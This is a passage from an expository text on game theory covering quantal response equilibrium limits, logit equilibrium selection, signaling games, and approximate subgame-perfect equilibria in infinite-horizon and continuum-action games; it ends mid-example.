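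In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2023) ask what players can work out if they know only how the shocks are distributed and that everyone is rational given their own shocks. In ordinary matching pennies with a particular spread of shocks, at least 28 per cent of players have shocks that favour heads so strongly that they choose it whatever they expect, and at least 28 per cent choose tails for the same reason. Once everyone allows for this, the minimum for each action rises to about 40 per cent. Repeating this reasoning raises it to about 45 per cent and then towards one half, the QRE value. In the lopsided version with precise players, the minimum stays close to zero, so this reasoning rules out almost nothing. Every QRE is consistent with such reasoning, but in most games so are many other patterns of choice.

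The problem is smaller when players see all earlier moves. The incumbent's probability of fighting after entry depends only on its own payoffs and the distribution of its shocks, so an entrant who knows both can calculate it without guessing what the incumbent expects. Players can work backward in the same way through the three-move and centipede games. They still need to know how noisy the others are, but they don't have to solve simultaneous equations.

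## Which equilibrium does quantal response pick out as noise vanishes?

As the precision λ goes to infinity, logit players' choices approach exact best responses, and their equilibria approach equilibria of the original game. In the entry game there is one AQRE for each λ, and these converge to "enter, accommodate". Other games have several possible limits. We can ask what all the limits have in common, and which one players would reach if they started from random choice and gradually became more precise.

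### Every limit is a sequential equilibrium

A proof needs only a bound on how much payoff a logit player gives up. The logit probabilities at an information set are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)+\frac{1}{\lambda}H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how evenly the player spreads probability over the actions. It is zero if one action is certain and at most $\ln m$ if there are $m$ actions. If the player chose the best action with certainty, the whole expression would equal the best payoff. The logit probabilities give it at least that value, so their expected payoff is at most $\ln(m)/\lambda$ below the best payoff.

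This bound holds the player's later choices fixed, while a conditional ε-equilibrium also limits the gain from changing several choices at once. Suppose the player moves at most $k$ times on any path. At the player's last move, no change gains more than $\ln(m)/\lambda$. At the move before, a better choice now adds at most $\ln(m)/\lambda$, and better play later adds at most another $\ln(m)/\lambda$. By backward induction, no change of strategy from any information set onwards gains more than $k\ln(m)/\lambda$.

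Every action in an AQRE has positive probability, so it is a fully mixed conditional ε-equilibrium, with $\varepsilon=k\ln(m)/\lambda$. Since ε goes to zero as λ grows, Myerson and Reny's theorem implies that the limit is part of a sequential equilibrium. In the three-move game, for example, the only possible limit is continuing to the end.

The argument relies on noise that enters separately at each information set. If players instead choose noisily among complete plans, the limits are still Nash equilibria, but they can rest on non-credible threats. Zhang (2012) gives an example in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*. Player 1 can help player 2, which lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by 2. If player 1 refuses, player 2 can impose a fine that lowers player 1's payoff by 5 and player 2's own by 1.

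If player 2 decides after seeing the refusal, the logit probability of a fine is $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$, which goes to zero as λ grows, so in the limit player 1 refuses. If player 2 instead chooses a plan in advance, a plan to fine lowers player 2's payoff only if player 1 refuses. As λ rises from zero, refusals become rare so quickly that player 2 has little reason to prefer either plan and still plans to fine about half the time. Player 1 then loses 2.5 on average by refusing and 1 by helping, so in the limit player 1 always helps.

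With a fine of 4, the threat fails only once λ is large enough. Player 1 helps about 69 per cent of the time at λ = 2 but only about 10 per cent at λ = 3, so the limit would be a poor predictor of how moderately noisy players behave in this game.

### A weakly dominated action can keep half the probability

Sequential equilibrium is all that the limit guarantees. It need not be perfect in Selten's sense, as this simultaneous game shows:

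| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

B is weakly dominated, because it does as well as A against L and worse against R. Player 2 gets 1 more from L and so chooses R with probability $r=1/(1+e^{\lambda})$. A is therefore worth $r$ more than B, and player 1 chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda r})$:

| Precision λ | Probability of R | Probability of A |
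|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.5001 |

Player 1 becomes more sensitive to payoff differences as λ grows, but the difference between A and B shrinks like $e^{-\lambda}$. So the product $\lambda r$ goes to zero, and player 1 ends up choosing at random between A and B.

In a perfect equilibrium, and also in Myerson's proper equilibrium, player 1 would choose A for certain, because any positive probability of R makes A the only best response. Under the logit rule, the worse of two actions has $e^{-\lambda d}$ times the probability of the better one, where $d$ is the gap between their payoffs. If $d$ stays roughly constant, this factor vanishes as $\lambda$ grows, as Myerson's condition requires, but it doesn't vanish if the gap closes fast enough. Velez and Brown (2023), in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium*, note that McKelvey and Palfrey's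 1995 paper already has an example of a limit with weakly dominated actions.

The result also depends on both players having the same precision. If player 1's precision were always $3/r$, which grows exponentially faster than player 2's, player 1 would choose A about 95 per cent of the time in the limit. Other ratios of the two precisions can give any limiting probability of A from one half upwards.

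The example works only because A and B tie against L. For generic payoffs, perfect and sequential equilibria are the same strategy profiles, so the limits of AQREs are also perfect.

### The path from random play

A game can have several logit limits. For instance, when two players each gain by matching the other's choice, both pure equilibria and the mixed one are logit limits. To choose among the limits, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed starting at λ = 0, where everyone chooses uniformly at random, and following the equilibrium from there as λ rises.

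A logit equilibrium solves as many equations as there are free probabilities, and λ adds one more unknown, so the solutions form curves. For almost all payoffs, these curves are smooth and never cross. One of them, the principal branch, starts from random play at λ = 0. It can't return to λ = 0, because there is only one solution there, and it can't run into itself. It must therefore continue to arbitrarily high λ, where it approaches a single Nash equilibrium. With AQREs, the limit is a single sequential equilibrium.

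The curve may bend back, so that λ falls for a while before rising again. Players whose precision only increases would have to jump to another equilibrium at such a bend. Harris, McCallum and Harré show in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that even a game with a single Nash equilibrium, such as some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, can have several logit equilibria at some levels of precision.

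The exceptions to uniqueness come from special payoffs. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Random play is then a logit equilibrium at every λ, but at λ = 2 the path splits, and new branches lead to the two equilibria in which the players reliably choose different actions. Zhang uses this game to show that the path need not select any equilibrium.

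Where the path does lead to one equilibrium, it can be hard to guess which. In another of Zhang's games, both players choose X, Y or Z, and each player's payoff depends on the two choices in the same way:

| Own choice | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Y** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Z** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As noise vanishes, the quantal response path leads to Y. This is despite X being the best response whenever the other player chooses X at least half the time, a property that many theories of equilibrium selection treat as decisive. Players at first drift towards Z, which is the best response to random play. Y does better than X against Z, so X becomes rare. Once X is rare, Y does better than Z as long as Y is more than half as common as Z.

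### How a computer follows the path

Zhang found that result with Gambit, a software package for game theory. Gambit uses an algorithm that Theodore Turocy developed in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) and extended to sequential games five years later. Starting from random play, the program calculates the direction of the curve from differential equations and takes a step that way. The step lands slightly off the curve, so the program corrects it with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation, and then takes another step. Because it moves along the curve instead of always raising λ, it can follow a bend. Recent versions of Gambit stop when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the game's payoff range by changing strategy.

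Sequential games create a numerical problem, because beliefs at rarely reached information sets are ratios of tiny probabilities. Suppose the two histories in an information set have probabilities $e^{-800}$ and $e^{-801}$. The player should assign the likelier one probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. But ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about $e^{-744}$, so both probabilities are rounded to zero and the belief becomes zero divided by zero.

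Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, therefore works with the logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithms here are −800 and −801, and their difference is all that the belief depends on. The logit rule also takes a simple form in logarithms:

$$\ln p(a)-\ln p(b)=\lambda\,[u(a)-u(b)].$$

Noisy choice among complete plans raises a different difficulty, the number of plans: ten decisions with two actions each give 1,024. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) avoids listing them by working with a player's possible sequences of actions, of which there are at most 21 here. Hou's path leads to a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be sequential, as the game with the fine shows.

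### Signaling games

In the beer–quiche game, quantal response determines which type makes more mistakes. Switching from quiche to beer raises the strong type's breakfast payoff by 1 and lowers the weak type's by 1, so whatever player 2 does, the switch is worth exactly 2 more to the strong type. The strong type's odds of choosing beer are therefore $e^{2\lambda}$ times the weak type's. At high precision, when beer is rare, player 2 can be almost sure that it comes from a strong type, and runs. The strong type then prefers beer. So the quiche outcome is not a limit of AQREs, and the logit selection agrees with the intuitive criterion.

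The two can also disagree. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and can either stay out, for a payoff of 0, or apply for a post. Player 2 sees the application but not the type, and accepts or rejects. The payoffs after an application are:

| Player 1's type | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | 1, 1 | −5, 0 |
| **Unqualified** | −0.5, 0 | −1, 1 |

In one sequential equilibrium, qualified types apply and player 2 accepts. In another, nobody applies because player 2 would reject. The intuitive criterion rules out the second equilibrium. An unqualified type loses by applying even if player 2 accepts, so player 2 should conclude that an applicant is qualified.

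The principal branch nevertheless leads to the equilibrium in which nobody applies. If player 2 accepts half the time, the expected payoff from applying is −2 for a qualified type and −0.75 for an unqualified one. Unqualified types therefore apply more often, so player 2 rejects more than half the time, which deters qualified types even more. At λ = 1, 30 per cent of unqualified types and 4 per cent of qualified types apply, and player 2 rejects 68 per cent of applicants. The rejection rate never falls below one half along the branch, because player 2 would reject exactly half the time only if both types applied equally often, and they don't at that rate of rejection.

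The intuitive criterion depends on which types could gain from a deviation under some response. The logit selection depends on how much each type would lose from the deviation under player 2's likely response. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the two conflict in some signaling games that experimenters had studied.

### The player with more at stake

For coordination games with two players and two actions each, we have a fairly complete picture of what the path selects. In this one, both (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are equilibria:

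| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 8, 1 |

The best-known selection rule is Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, which multiplies the amounts that the two players would lose by deviating alone. The products are 12 for (Up, Left) and 8 for (Down, Right), so (Up, Left) is risk dominant. The logit path goes to the other equilibrium:

| Precision λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
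|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Against random play, Down is worth 2 more than Up to player 1, while Left is worth only 1 more than Right to player 2. At first, player 1 therefore favors Down more strongly than player 2 favors Left. By the time player 2 is sensitive enough to payoffs to choose Left consistently, player 1 is already choosing Down most of the time.

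Turocy's 2005 paper stated that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. Zhang traced the error to a step in the proof that uses a condition stronger than risk dominance, namely that each player's action in the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the best response to random play. The path does select the risk-dominant equilibrium when this condition holds, but in the game above it holds only for player 2. Zhang and Hofbauer published the corrected analysis in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016).

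The dependence on stakes is awkward for a theory of selection. If we multiply all of player 2's payoffs by 4, the best responses, the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium all stay the same, but the logit path now leads to (Up, Left). In standard theory, the units of a player's utility are arbitrary and we can't compare them with another player's, but by using the same λ for both players, we implicitly compare them. This matters less if payoffs are sums of money and we have reason to think both players notice a dollar's difference equally well.

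### Does the selection depend on the logit form?

In two-by-two coordination games, the type of noise hardly affects which equilibrium is selected. Zhang repeated the analysis with six kinds of noise, including normal errors and the much more extreme Cauchy errors, and found that the boundary between selecting one equilibrium and selecting the other barely moves. Harsanyi's logarithmic game has an exact rule, which adds the square roots of the two players' losses from deviating alone and selects the equilibrium with the larger sum. In the game above, the sums are 3.73 for (Up, Left) and 3.83 for (Down, Right), so this rule selects (Down, Right), as the logit path does.

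A path from random play to a Nash equilibrium also exists for many other response rules. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) requires the rule to be smooth, to favour better actions, and to make the probability of a worse action relative to a better one vanish as noise does. The conditions for regular QRE don't ensure the last requirement. A player who follows the logit rule half the time and otherwise picks at random satisfies those conditions at every λ but never comes close to a best response.

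With three or more actions, the shape of the noise can determine which equilibria are limits. In Myerson's game with actions T, M and B for player 1 and L, C and R for player 2, the equilibrium (M, C) is perfect but not proper. It can be a limit only if R is at least half as common a mistake as L. Playing R instead of L lowers player 2's payoff by about 7, so the logit rule makes R only $e^{-7\lambda}$ times as common as L, and (M, C) is not a limit.

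Now suppose each player's payoff shocks are usually tiny but, with a small probability η, so large that the player is equally likely to pick any action. L and R are then equally common mistakes, and M is worth η/3 more than T. If the tiny shocks are much smaller than η/3, players choose M and C whenever their shocks are tiny, so play converges to (M, C) as η goes to zero. Better actions are always more likely than worse ones under this noise too, so ruling out (M, C) requires knowing how common very large shocks are compared with small ones.

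Velez and Brown ask what remains without committing to any shape. They define an empirical equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of profiles in which players choose one action more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff. The concept covers games in which all players move once, simultaneously. They prove that the empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular QREs as players approach best responses.

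In the game with A and B, the empirical equilibria are those in which player 1 chooses A at least half the time. In Myerson's game they are (T, L) and (M, C). Velez and Brown also vary the worst payoff that a player can get from T or L, which is −9 in Myerson's version. If that payoff is $-7-c$ instead, M is better than T only if R is at least $1/c$ times as common as L. Since R is the worse mistake, it can't be more common than L, so (M, C) is an empirical equilibrium only if $c$ is greater than 1. Velez and Brown expect behaviour to depend on the size of the possible loss, though not to change abruptly at $c = 1$. The size of the loss has no effect on whether (M, C) is perfect or proper.

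Proper equilibria can also fail to be empirical. If every payoff in a game is zero, every profile is proper. But only uniform random choice is an empirical equilibrium, because no action pays more than another and so none is chosen more often.

Models with payoff shocks reach fewer equilibria than regular QRE does, even if we allow every distribution of shocks that favours better actions. Velez and Brown prove that, whenever some player has at least three actions, some payoffs give the game an empirical equilibrium that none of these models can reach. The logit rule illustrates this kind of restriction. If three actions are worth 0, 0.4 and 1, it gives the middle one a probability of at most one third for every λ, whereas a regular QRE can give it almost one half.

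Actions that no rational player would use can also affect where the path leads. In one of Zhang's examples, two players choose between X and Y, and each gets 5 if both choose X and 4 if both choose Y. A player who chooses X alone gets 2, and one who chooses Y alone gets 1. The path leads to X. Zhang then adds an action Z that is always worse than Y. Against Z, Y earns 7 and X earns 0. Early on the path, players are imprecise and use Z fairly often, which makes Y attractive, and the path now leads to Y. Zhang proves that adding one suitable action of this kind can make the path lead to any symmetric equilibrium in which each player has a single best response.

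### Would experience make players precise?

The case for taking the limit seriously is that players may estimate payoffs more accurately as they gain experience with a game, as McKelvey and Palfrey suggested in 1995. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, observe that estimates of λ tend to rise over the rounds of an experiment, though not in every case. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, argues that learning can stop well short of a Nash equilibrium, because experience improves a player's estimates only while the other players' behaviour is steady.

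Compte's players start by choosing at random. At each level of precision, they repeatedly adjust their logit choices to each other's latest choice probabilities. Precision rises by a small step each time these probabilities settle down, and stops rising if they start to cycle.

Compte applies this to a version of the centipede game with 100 possible exit dates and a pie that grows by the same amount at each date. The player who exits earlier gets 70 per cent of the pie. Choices settle down for precisions up to 0.3, and at 0.3 the most common exit date is 42. From 0.31 to 29.9 they cycle. At a precision of 10, for example, the best exit date falls from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60. Once nearly everyone exits early, payoffs are so small that a late exit loses little. Many players then drift back to late dates, which makes waiting worthwhile again. Above 29.9, choices settle close to immediate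 exit, but players whose precision rises in small steps never reach that outcome.

The same obstacle arises in games without a pure equilibrium, such as the lopsided version of matching pennies. Choices in these games generally become unstable at some finite precision, so the process can't reach the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary matching pennies is an exception because the process starts at its Nash equilibrium, uniform random play.

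The seriousness of the obstacle depends on how people adjust. Compte's players respond fully to the latest probabilities, and Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would make behaviour more stable and bring it closer to Nash equilibrium. The obstacle also depends on players choosing an exit date in advance. If they instead took turns and learned about each move separately, as in an AQRE, choices at the last move would settle immediately at any precision, because they depend only on that player's own payoffs. Choices at the move before would settle next, and so on back to the start. The difficulty would then be that players who usually exit early get little practice at the later moves.

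## What changes when the horizon or the set of actions is infinite?

The limit results so far rely in two ways on the game being finite. First, expected payoffs in a finite game vary continuously with the strategies, so a limit of nearly optimal play is exactly optimal. If the game has no last round, payoffs may jump. Second, players in a finite game can give every action positive probability, so that play can reach every decision. If a firm may choose any price between 0 and 1, no strategy can give positive probability to every price.

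### When the distant future hardly matters

In a game without a last round, a sequence of strategy profiles converges if the behaviour the profiles prescribe after each history converges. Profiles far along the sequence may still differ completely from the limit profile after some distant date. Their payoffs are guaranteed to be close to the limit profile's only if play after that date has little effect on payoffs.

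Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced a condition that ensures this in 1983. With a common discount factor $\delta$, a game is continuous at infinity if, for every player $i$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \sup_{\sigma,\,\sigma',\,h:\;t(h)=t}\ \delta^{t}\,\big|u_i(\sigma\mid h)-u_i(\sigma'\mid h)\big| \;=\; 0 .$$

The expression inside the limit is the most that play from date $t$ onwards can change a player's payoff, valued at the start of the game. Discounting and a bound on each period's payoffs are enough to make it go to zero as $t$ grows, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

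Mailath and colleagues adapt an argument of Fudenberg and Levine to show that, in such games, every limit of ex ante perfect ε-equilibria as ε goes to zero is subgame perfect. Suppose that the approximate equilibria $\sigma_n$ converge to $\sigma$, but that after some history a player could gain $\gamma>0$, valued at the start of the game, by deviating from $\sigma$. Once ε is below $\gamma/4$, the same deviation gains at most $\gamma/4$ against $\sigma_n$. For large $n$, $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma$ prescribe almost the same behaviour up to a distant date, and behaviour after that date hardly affects payoffs. Replacing $\sigma_n$ with $\sigma$ therefore changes the payoffs from deviating and from not deviating by less than $\gamma/4$ each. So the deviation gains less than $3\gamma/4$ against $\sigma$, which contradicts the assumption that it gains $\gamma$.

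As the tolerance falls and the game gets longer, the trigger strategies that sustain cooperation in Radner's finite games converge to trigger strategies in a game that never ends. Cooperation is subgame perfect there, because there is no last round in which to defect.

The same argument shows that exact equilibria exist. We can cut an infinite game off at round $m$, find an equilibrium of the finite game, and let the players follow some fixed rule afterwards. A player who deviates from these strategies in the infinite game can gain at most what play after round $m$ can be worth. As $m$ grows, this bound goes to zero, and some subsequence of the strategy profiles converges to an exact equilibrium. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) applies this method to a game with private information.

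### A surplus that grows as fast as players discount it

Mailath and colleagues also give a game that is not continuous at infinity. Two players face a surplus worth $\delta^{-t}$ in period $t$. In each period, both announce "take" or "pass" at the same time, and the game ends as soon as anyone takes. A player who takes alone gets half the surplus, and the other gets nothing. If both take, they lose 1 from the surplus and split the rest.

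The surplus grows at the same rate as the players discount it, so taking alone in any period is worth 1/2, valued at the start. On the same valuation, a joint take in period $t$ gives each player $\tfrac12(1-\delta^t)$. Half a unit, valued at the start, still depends on what the players do next, however many times they have passed.

Suppose both players plan to pass before period $T$ and to take from then on. A player's best deviation is to take alone in an earlier period, which gains $\tfrac12\delta^T$, valued at the start. With $\delta=0.95$, this gain is within a tolerance of 0.01 if $T$ is at least 77, and within 0.0001 if $T$ is at least 167. So for every positive tolerance, these plans form an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium if $T$ is late enough.

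Measured in period $T-1$, though, taking alone is worth $\delta/2 = 0.475$ more than waiting one period for the joint take, however large $T$ is. If the tolerance is below 0.475, at least one player must take in period 0 in any contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium in pure strategies.

As the ex ante tolerance falls and $T$ grows, the players' plans converge to passing for ever. Each player's payoff approaches 1/2 along the sequence, but passing for ever gives both players 0. Passing for ever is not even a Nash equilibrium, since either player could get 1/2 by taking alone.

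### An answer where no exact equilibrium exists

Some infinite games have an equilibrium only if we allow a tolerance. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) begins with a one-player game. The player can stop in any period $t=1,2,3,\dots$ for a payoff of $1-1/t$, and gets 0 if she never stops. Stopping one period later always gives her a higher payoff, so she has no optimal strategy.

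A player who accepts a loss of 0.01 can stop in period 100. If she also plans to stop in every later period, her payoff is within 0.01 of the best possible at every point of the game, so her plan is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, meaning an ε-equilibrium in every subgame. As the tolerance falls to zero, the payoff approaches 1, but the plans converge to never stopping, which gives 0.

Similar gaps arise in standard models of price competition and auctions, where a competitor may want to undercut or outbid a rival by as little as possible. Flesch and colleagues argue that giving up a small extra profit is reasonable if it makes stable behaviour possible. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that any game where players see all earlier moves has a pure-strategy ε-Nash equilibrium for every positive ε, provided that payoffs are bounded and meet a mild technical condition. Existence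 is harder to guarantee when strategies must be ε-optimal in every subgame.

### Threats that are carried out only rarely

Flesch and colleagues study a game that Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille introduced in 2003. Alice can stop in even periods and Bob in odd ones, with these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | −1 | 2 |
| Bob stops | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

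Alice will stop only if she expects Bob to stop if she doesn't. But if Alice is about to stop, Bob prefers to wait for his 2, so his threat to stop isn't credible. If neither plans to stop, the game goes on forever, and Bob would rather stop and get 1. So no pair of strategies gives both players exact best responses in every subgame.

With a tolerance for small losses, Bob can stop with probability ε whenever he moves, while Alice always stops. This threat lowers Bob's expected payoff by only ε, because stopping gives him 1 less than waiting. If Alice never stopped, Bob would eventually stop with probability 1 because he repeats the threat at every move, so she does best to stop at once.

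Flesch and colleagues' strong subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium requires every action played with positive probability to have a payoff within ε of the best. Dilmé's sequential ε-equilibrium has a similar requirement but exempts trembles. The strong subgame-perfect version rules out Bob's threat, and the game has no such equilibrium for any ε below 1/7.

In a variant, no strategies satisfy even the weaker definition when ε is small. Whoever has the move either keeps it or passes it. If Alice eventually keeps the move for good, the payoffs are those for Alice stopping above, and if Bob does, they are those for Bob stopping. Otherwise both get 0. Bob can now punish Alice only by keeping the move for good. If there were any chance of his doing so, play could reach a point where he was almost sure to keep it for good and get about 1. He could then gain nearly 1 by passing to Alice, who would end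 up keeping the move. His threat is therefore not credible, and the game has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/7.

The two games differ in how often payoffs jump. In the stopping game, they jump only at the play in which nobody ever stops. In the variant, they jump at every play, because all three pairs of payoffs remain possible after any history. Flesch and Predtetchinski (2015), in *Subgame-perfect ε-equilibria in perfect information games with sigma-discrete discontinuities*, prove that a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε if payoffs are bounded and jump only on a sigma-discrete set of plays. With finitely many actions at each move, this means that the set is countable. For any set of plays that is not sigma-discrete, they construct a game whose payoffs are continuous outside that set but that has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for small ε.

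Other existence results restrict the direction of the jumps. Subgame-perfect ε-equilibria exist if plays that agree with a given play for long enough are never much worse than it for any player, or if they are never much better for any player. Flesch and Predtetchinski (2016) unify these cases in *Subgame-Perfect ε-Equilibria in Perfect Information Games with Common Preferences at the Limit* and obtain equilibria in pure strategies. In the stopping game, never stopping is better than a late stop for Alice but worse for Bob, so the jumps go in opposite directions. Solan and Vieille showed that this game has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in pure strategies for small ε.

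### Quitting games

When players move simultaneously, even the existence of ε-Nash equilibria is partly unresolved. In a quitting game, each player chooses in every period whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit but not on when. If nobody ever quits, the players get fixed payoffs.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2020), in *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games*, explain that the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists fail because payoffs can jump when strategies converge. Suppose two players each quit with probability $1/k$ in every period. The game is certain to end eventually. With $k=100$, both players quit at once only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise each is equally likely to be the one who quits alone. As $k$ grows, the expected payoff therefore approaches the average of the payoffs from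 the two ways one player can quit alone. But the strategies converge to never quitting, which gives the payoff for continuing for ever.

Their remedy is to measure the progress of a game by the probability that it has already ended. In the example, when $k$ is very large, each player accounts for half of every increase in this probability. This description has a sensible limit even though the strategies don't: the players quit at equal rates in continuous time. Such descriptions are called absorption paths, and payoffs vary continuously with them. When every action in the approximate equilibria is nearly optimal, their limits satisfy an exact optimality condition. Conversely, any path that satisfies this condition yields an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε.

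Every quitting game with two or three players has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. Whether this holds for four or more players is an open problem. Solan and Solan proved in 2020 that it holds if players see a new public random signal before each period, which lets them coordinate on who might quit next.

*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) replaces that artificial signal with information that is already part of the game. It studies stopping games, which generalise quitting games by letting payoffs vary randomly over time. An ε-equilibrium exists with any number of players if new public random events keep occurring, for example if everyone sees a coin toss in each period. The players can then use blocks of future events as a shared lottery. With three players, an ε-equilibrium exists even without this randomness.

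The theorem does not settle the problem for quitting games, because players there learn only that nobody has quit. Simon and colleagues note that the difficulty comes entirely from the infinite horizon, since backward induction solves any version with a last period. More generally, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), it is also unknown whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff, roughly one that the players can approximately sustain whenever they are patient enough.

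### A short game with infinitely many actions

Infinitely many actions can cause problems even in a game with three moves. Player 1 either stays out, which gives both players 0, or enters and then names a positive whole number $a$. Player 2 then answers yes or no. Yes gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0, while no gives player 1 $-1/a$ and player 2 $1/a$.

Player 2 always does better by answering no, so player 1 should stay out. But if players tolerate a loss of ε after every history, player 2 may answer yes to any number of at least $1/\varepsilon$. Player 1 can then enter, name such a number and get 1. This works for every positive ε, but as ε approaches 0 the number grows without bound and the strategies do not converge.

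One response is to let the tolerance depend on the history. If the tolerance after the number $a$ is $1/(2a)$ and applies to each action separately, player 2 must always answer no. In games with perfect information and bounded, continuous payoffs, an approximate equilibrium exists for any schedule of positive tolerances, however quickly they fall.

Whether the outcome in which player 1 enters is absurd depends on a small detail, namely whether player 1 can name an amount of exactly 0. Suppose player 1 could name any amount $c$ from 0 to 1, including 0, and $c$ replaced $1/a$ in the payoffs. Player 2 would lose nothing by answering yes to 0, so entering, naming 0 and getting a yes would be an exact subgame perfect outcome.

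### Why a fine grid is not a safe substitute

With a continuum of actions, trembles in the usual sense are impossible because they give every action positive probability. At most ten actions can each have a probability of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can each have at least 1/100, and so on, so a strategy can give positive probability to only countably many actions.

Myerson and Reny show that it can be a mistake to replace the continuum of actions with a finite grid, find the sequential equilibria and then make the grid finer. In their example, chance picks $\theta=1$ with probability 1/4 and $\theta=2$ with probability 3/4. Without seeing $\theta$, player 1 chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Player 2 sees only $x^\theta$, which is either $x$ or $x^2$, and guesses $\theta$. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, and player 1 gets 1 whenever player 2 guesses $\theta=1$.

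Suppose player 1 can choose only multiples of 0.1. If player 2 sees 0.9, $\theta$ must be 1, because the square root of 0.9 is not on the grid. Player 1 can therefore choose 0.9 and get 1 whenever $\theta=1$, for an expected payoff of at least 1/4. Player 1 cannot get more than this in equilibrium. Let $x$ be the smallest number strictly between 0 and 1 that player 1 ever uses. Since $x^2<x$, player 2 sees $x^2$ only when $\theta=2$, and so guesses 2. Player 1's expected payoff is exactly 1/4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium on any finite grid that includes a number strictly between 0 and 1, however fine the grid is.

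In the true game, player 1 could switch from 0.9 to its square root, about 0.949. Player 2 would then see 0.9 when $\theta=2$ and guess 1, which would give player 1 at least 3/4. The equilibrium on the grid depends on player 1 being unable to choose that square root.

We can show that player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the true game. Let player 2 guess 1 with probability $a$ when $\theta=1$ and with probability $b$ when $\theta=2$. Always guessing 2 would give player 2 a payoff of 3/4, so in equilibrium

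$$\tfrac14 a+\tfrac34(1-b)\ \ge\ \tfrac34,\quad\text{and therefore}\quad \tfrac34 b\ \le\ \tfrac14 a .$$

Player 1's payoff, $\tfrac14a+\tfrac34b$, is then at most $\tfrac12a$. But player 1 could replace every choice of $x$ with its square root. When $\theta=2$, player 2 would see exactly what she used to see when $\theta=1$, so player 1 would get at least $\tfrac34a$. This deviation is profitable unless $a=0$, in which case $b$ and player 1's payoff are also zero.

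The same calculation with a tolerance of ε gives player 1 at most 5ε, if we measure the tolerance against every strategy in the true game. Myerson and Reny therefore keep the infinite game and relax optimality, instead of simplifying the game and solving it exactly.

### Perturbations that eventually reach every action

Their definition replaces sequences of fully mixed strategies with nets, which are generalised sequences. For example, a net can have one strategy for each finite list of actions, giving a small positive probability to every action on the list. Further along the net, the lists get longer and the probabilities get smaller. Each action is on every list from some point onwards, even though no single list contains all the actions. An ordinary sequence can't achieve this, because its strategies together give positive probability to only countably many actions.

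Myerson and Reny perturb chance moves as well as players' choices. Suppose a player sees the number 0.37, which could be a random draw from a continuum or another player's mistake. The probability of drawing exactly 0.37 is zero. If only players trembled, the mistake would have positive probability, so the observer would always attribute the number to a mistake. Perturbing chance as well allows either explanation. But it can also support equilibria that seem unreasonable, so Myerson and Reny allow the analyst to restrict the perturbations of chance.

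A profile is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if some net of this kind converges to it and every profile in the net is a conditional ε-equilibrium of the correspondingly perturbed game. Every perfect conditional ε-equilibrium is also a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. A weaker requirement is that every open set of actions, such as every interval of prices, has positive probability. Myerson and Reny show that this can admit profiles that are not subgame perfect, because behaviour after a particular action may go untested.

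As ε goes to zero, the strategies in approximate equilibria may have no useful limit, but we can instead take limits of the probability distributions over outcomes. Such limits provably exist for a large class of games with infinitely many signals and actions. In finite games, they are exactly the outcome distributions of sequential equilibria.

A game from Greinecker and colleagues shows how the strategies can fail to converge properly. Ann chooses a number $a_1$ between 0 and 1 while Bob chooses $b$, either 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product $a_1b$ and guesses Bob's choice. If she guesses wrong, she loses 1 and Bob gains 1. In either case, she also loses $a_1$.

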